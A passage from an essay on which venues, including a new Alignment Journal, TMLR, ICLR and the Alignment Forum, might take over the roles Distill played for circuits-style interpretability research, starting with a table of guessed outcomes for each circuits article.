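| *An Overview of Early Vision* | InceptionV1's first layers contain certain families of neurons | Declined |
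| *Curve Detectors* | Ten neurons detect curves | Declined |
| *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* | Networks learn rotated or resized copies of one feature | Declined, but the authors could build a general claim on it |
| *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | One unexpected feature appears in several vision models | Declined |
| *Curve Circuits* | The weights carry out an algorithm that people can copy by hand | Declined |
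| *Visualizing Weights* | Some methods make weights readable, and some shortcuts mislead | Declined, but the authors could formalize when a method fails |
| *Branch Specialization* | Related neurons gather in the same branch of a layer | Declined, but the authors could build a general claim on it |
| *Weight Banding* | A loss of information about position helps to cause the stripes | Declined, but the authors could build a general claim on it |

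The outcomes are guesses, and an editor might be more generous. Daniel Murfet, one of the eight, works on interpretability. Even so, Olah and colleagues wanted falsifiable claims about a particular network, while the journal's editors want claims that don't depend on the network.

The journal's rule makes sense because expert reviewers are scarce and their time is better used on results that last. Companies replace their models every few months, so a finding that holds for only one model may be obsolete before its review is finished. The thread's authors had the same worry, which is why universality mattered to them.

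General claims have to be based on observations. Researchers described superposition in InceptionV1's car neurons before they had much theory about it, and some venue has to publish descriptive work like that. The Alignment Journal can leave it to other venues without harming the field, as long as they publish it, and TMLR and the workshops probably will. The journal's founders say they are filling a gap left by existing venues, but they don't mean descriptive circuits research.

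### Work that no venue has clearly taken over

None of these venues promises the editorial mentorship that Distill's editors considered their largest task behind the scenes. VISxAI and ICLR judge the work authors submit. A paid reviewer at the Alignment Journal may write a long and helpful report, but only after the paper is complete, and Distill's editors found that advice at that stage often came too late. Research fellowships offer early guidance to the people they select, mostly on the research and less on how to explain it.

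Software may replace some of the editing Distill provided. ICLR has made Google's Paper Assistant Tool, an AI system that comments on drafts, available to people preparing submissions. Unlike a volunteer editor, it can handle any number of drafts and plays no part in acceptance decisions. It would have saved Distill's editors some time, particularly on errors and wording. Carter's work on Goh's diagrams was different because he redesigned the figures himself.

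None of these venues regularly organizes public debates about a disputed paper, as Distill did once, in 2019. Anthropic invites signed criticism of some of its papers, but it picks the critics. The Alignment Journal is better placed to do this neutrally. It welcomes refutations of published results and plans to let reviewers post versions of their comments. The plan doesn't include the authors' replies, so readers would see only the reviewers' side unless the authors answered elsewhere.

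Distill's open thread, where a stranger could ask for a small project and perhaps publish the result, has no obvious successor either. The ICLR track takes short pieces and the Alignment Forum takes almost anything, but neither gathers small results on one topic into a series that people can cite as a whole. Anthropic's thread does, but only for its own staff and chosen collaborators. Anyone reviving Distill's format would also need people with time to help newcomers finish their projects, since outsiders led none of the nine circuits articles.
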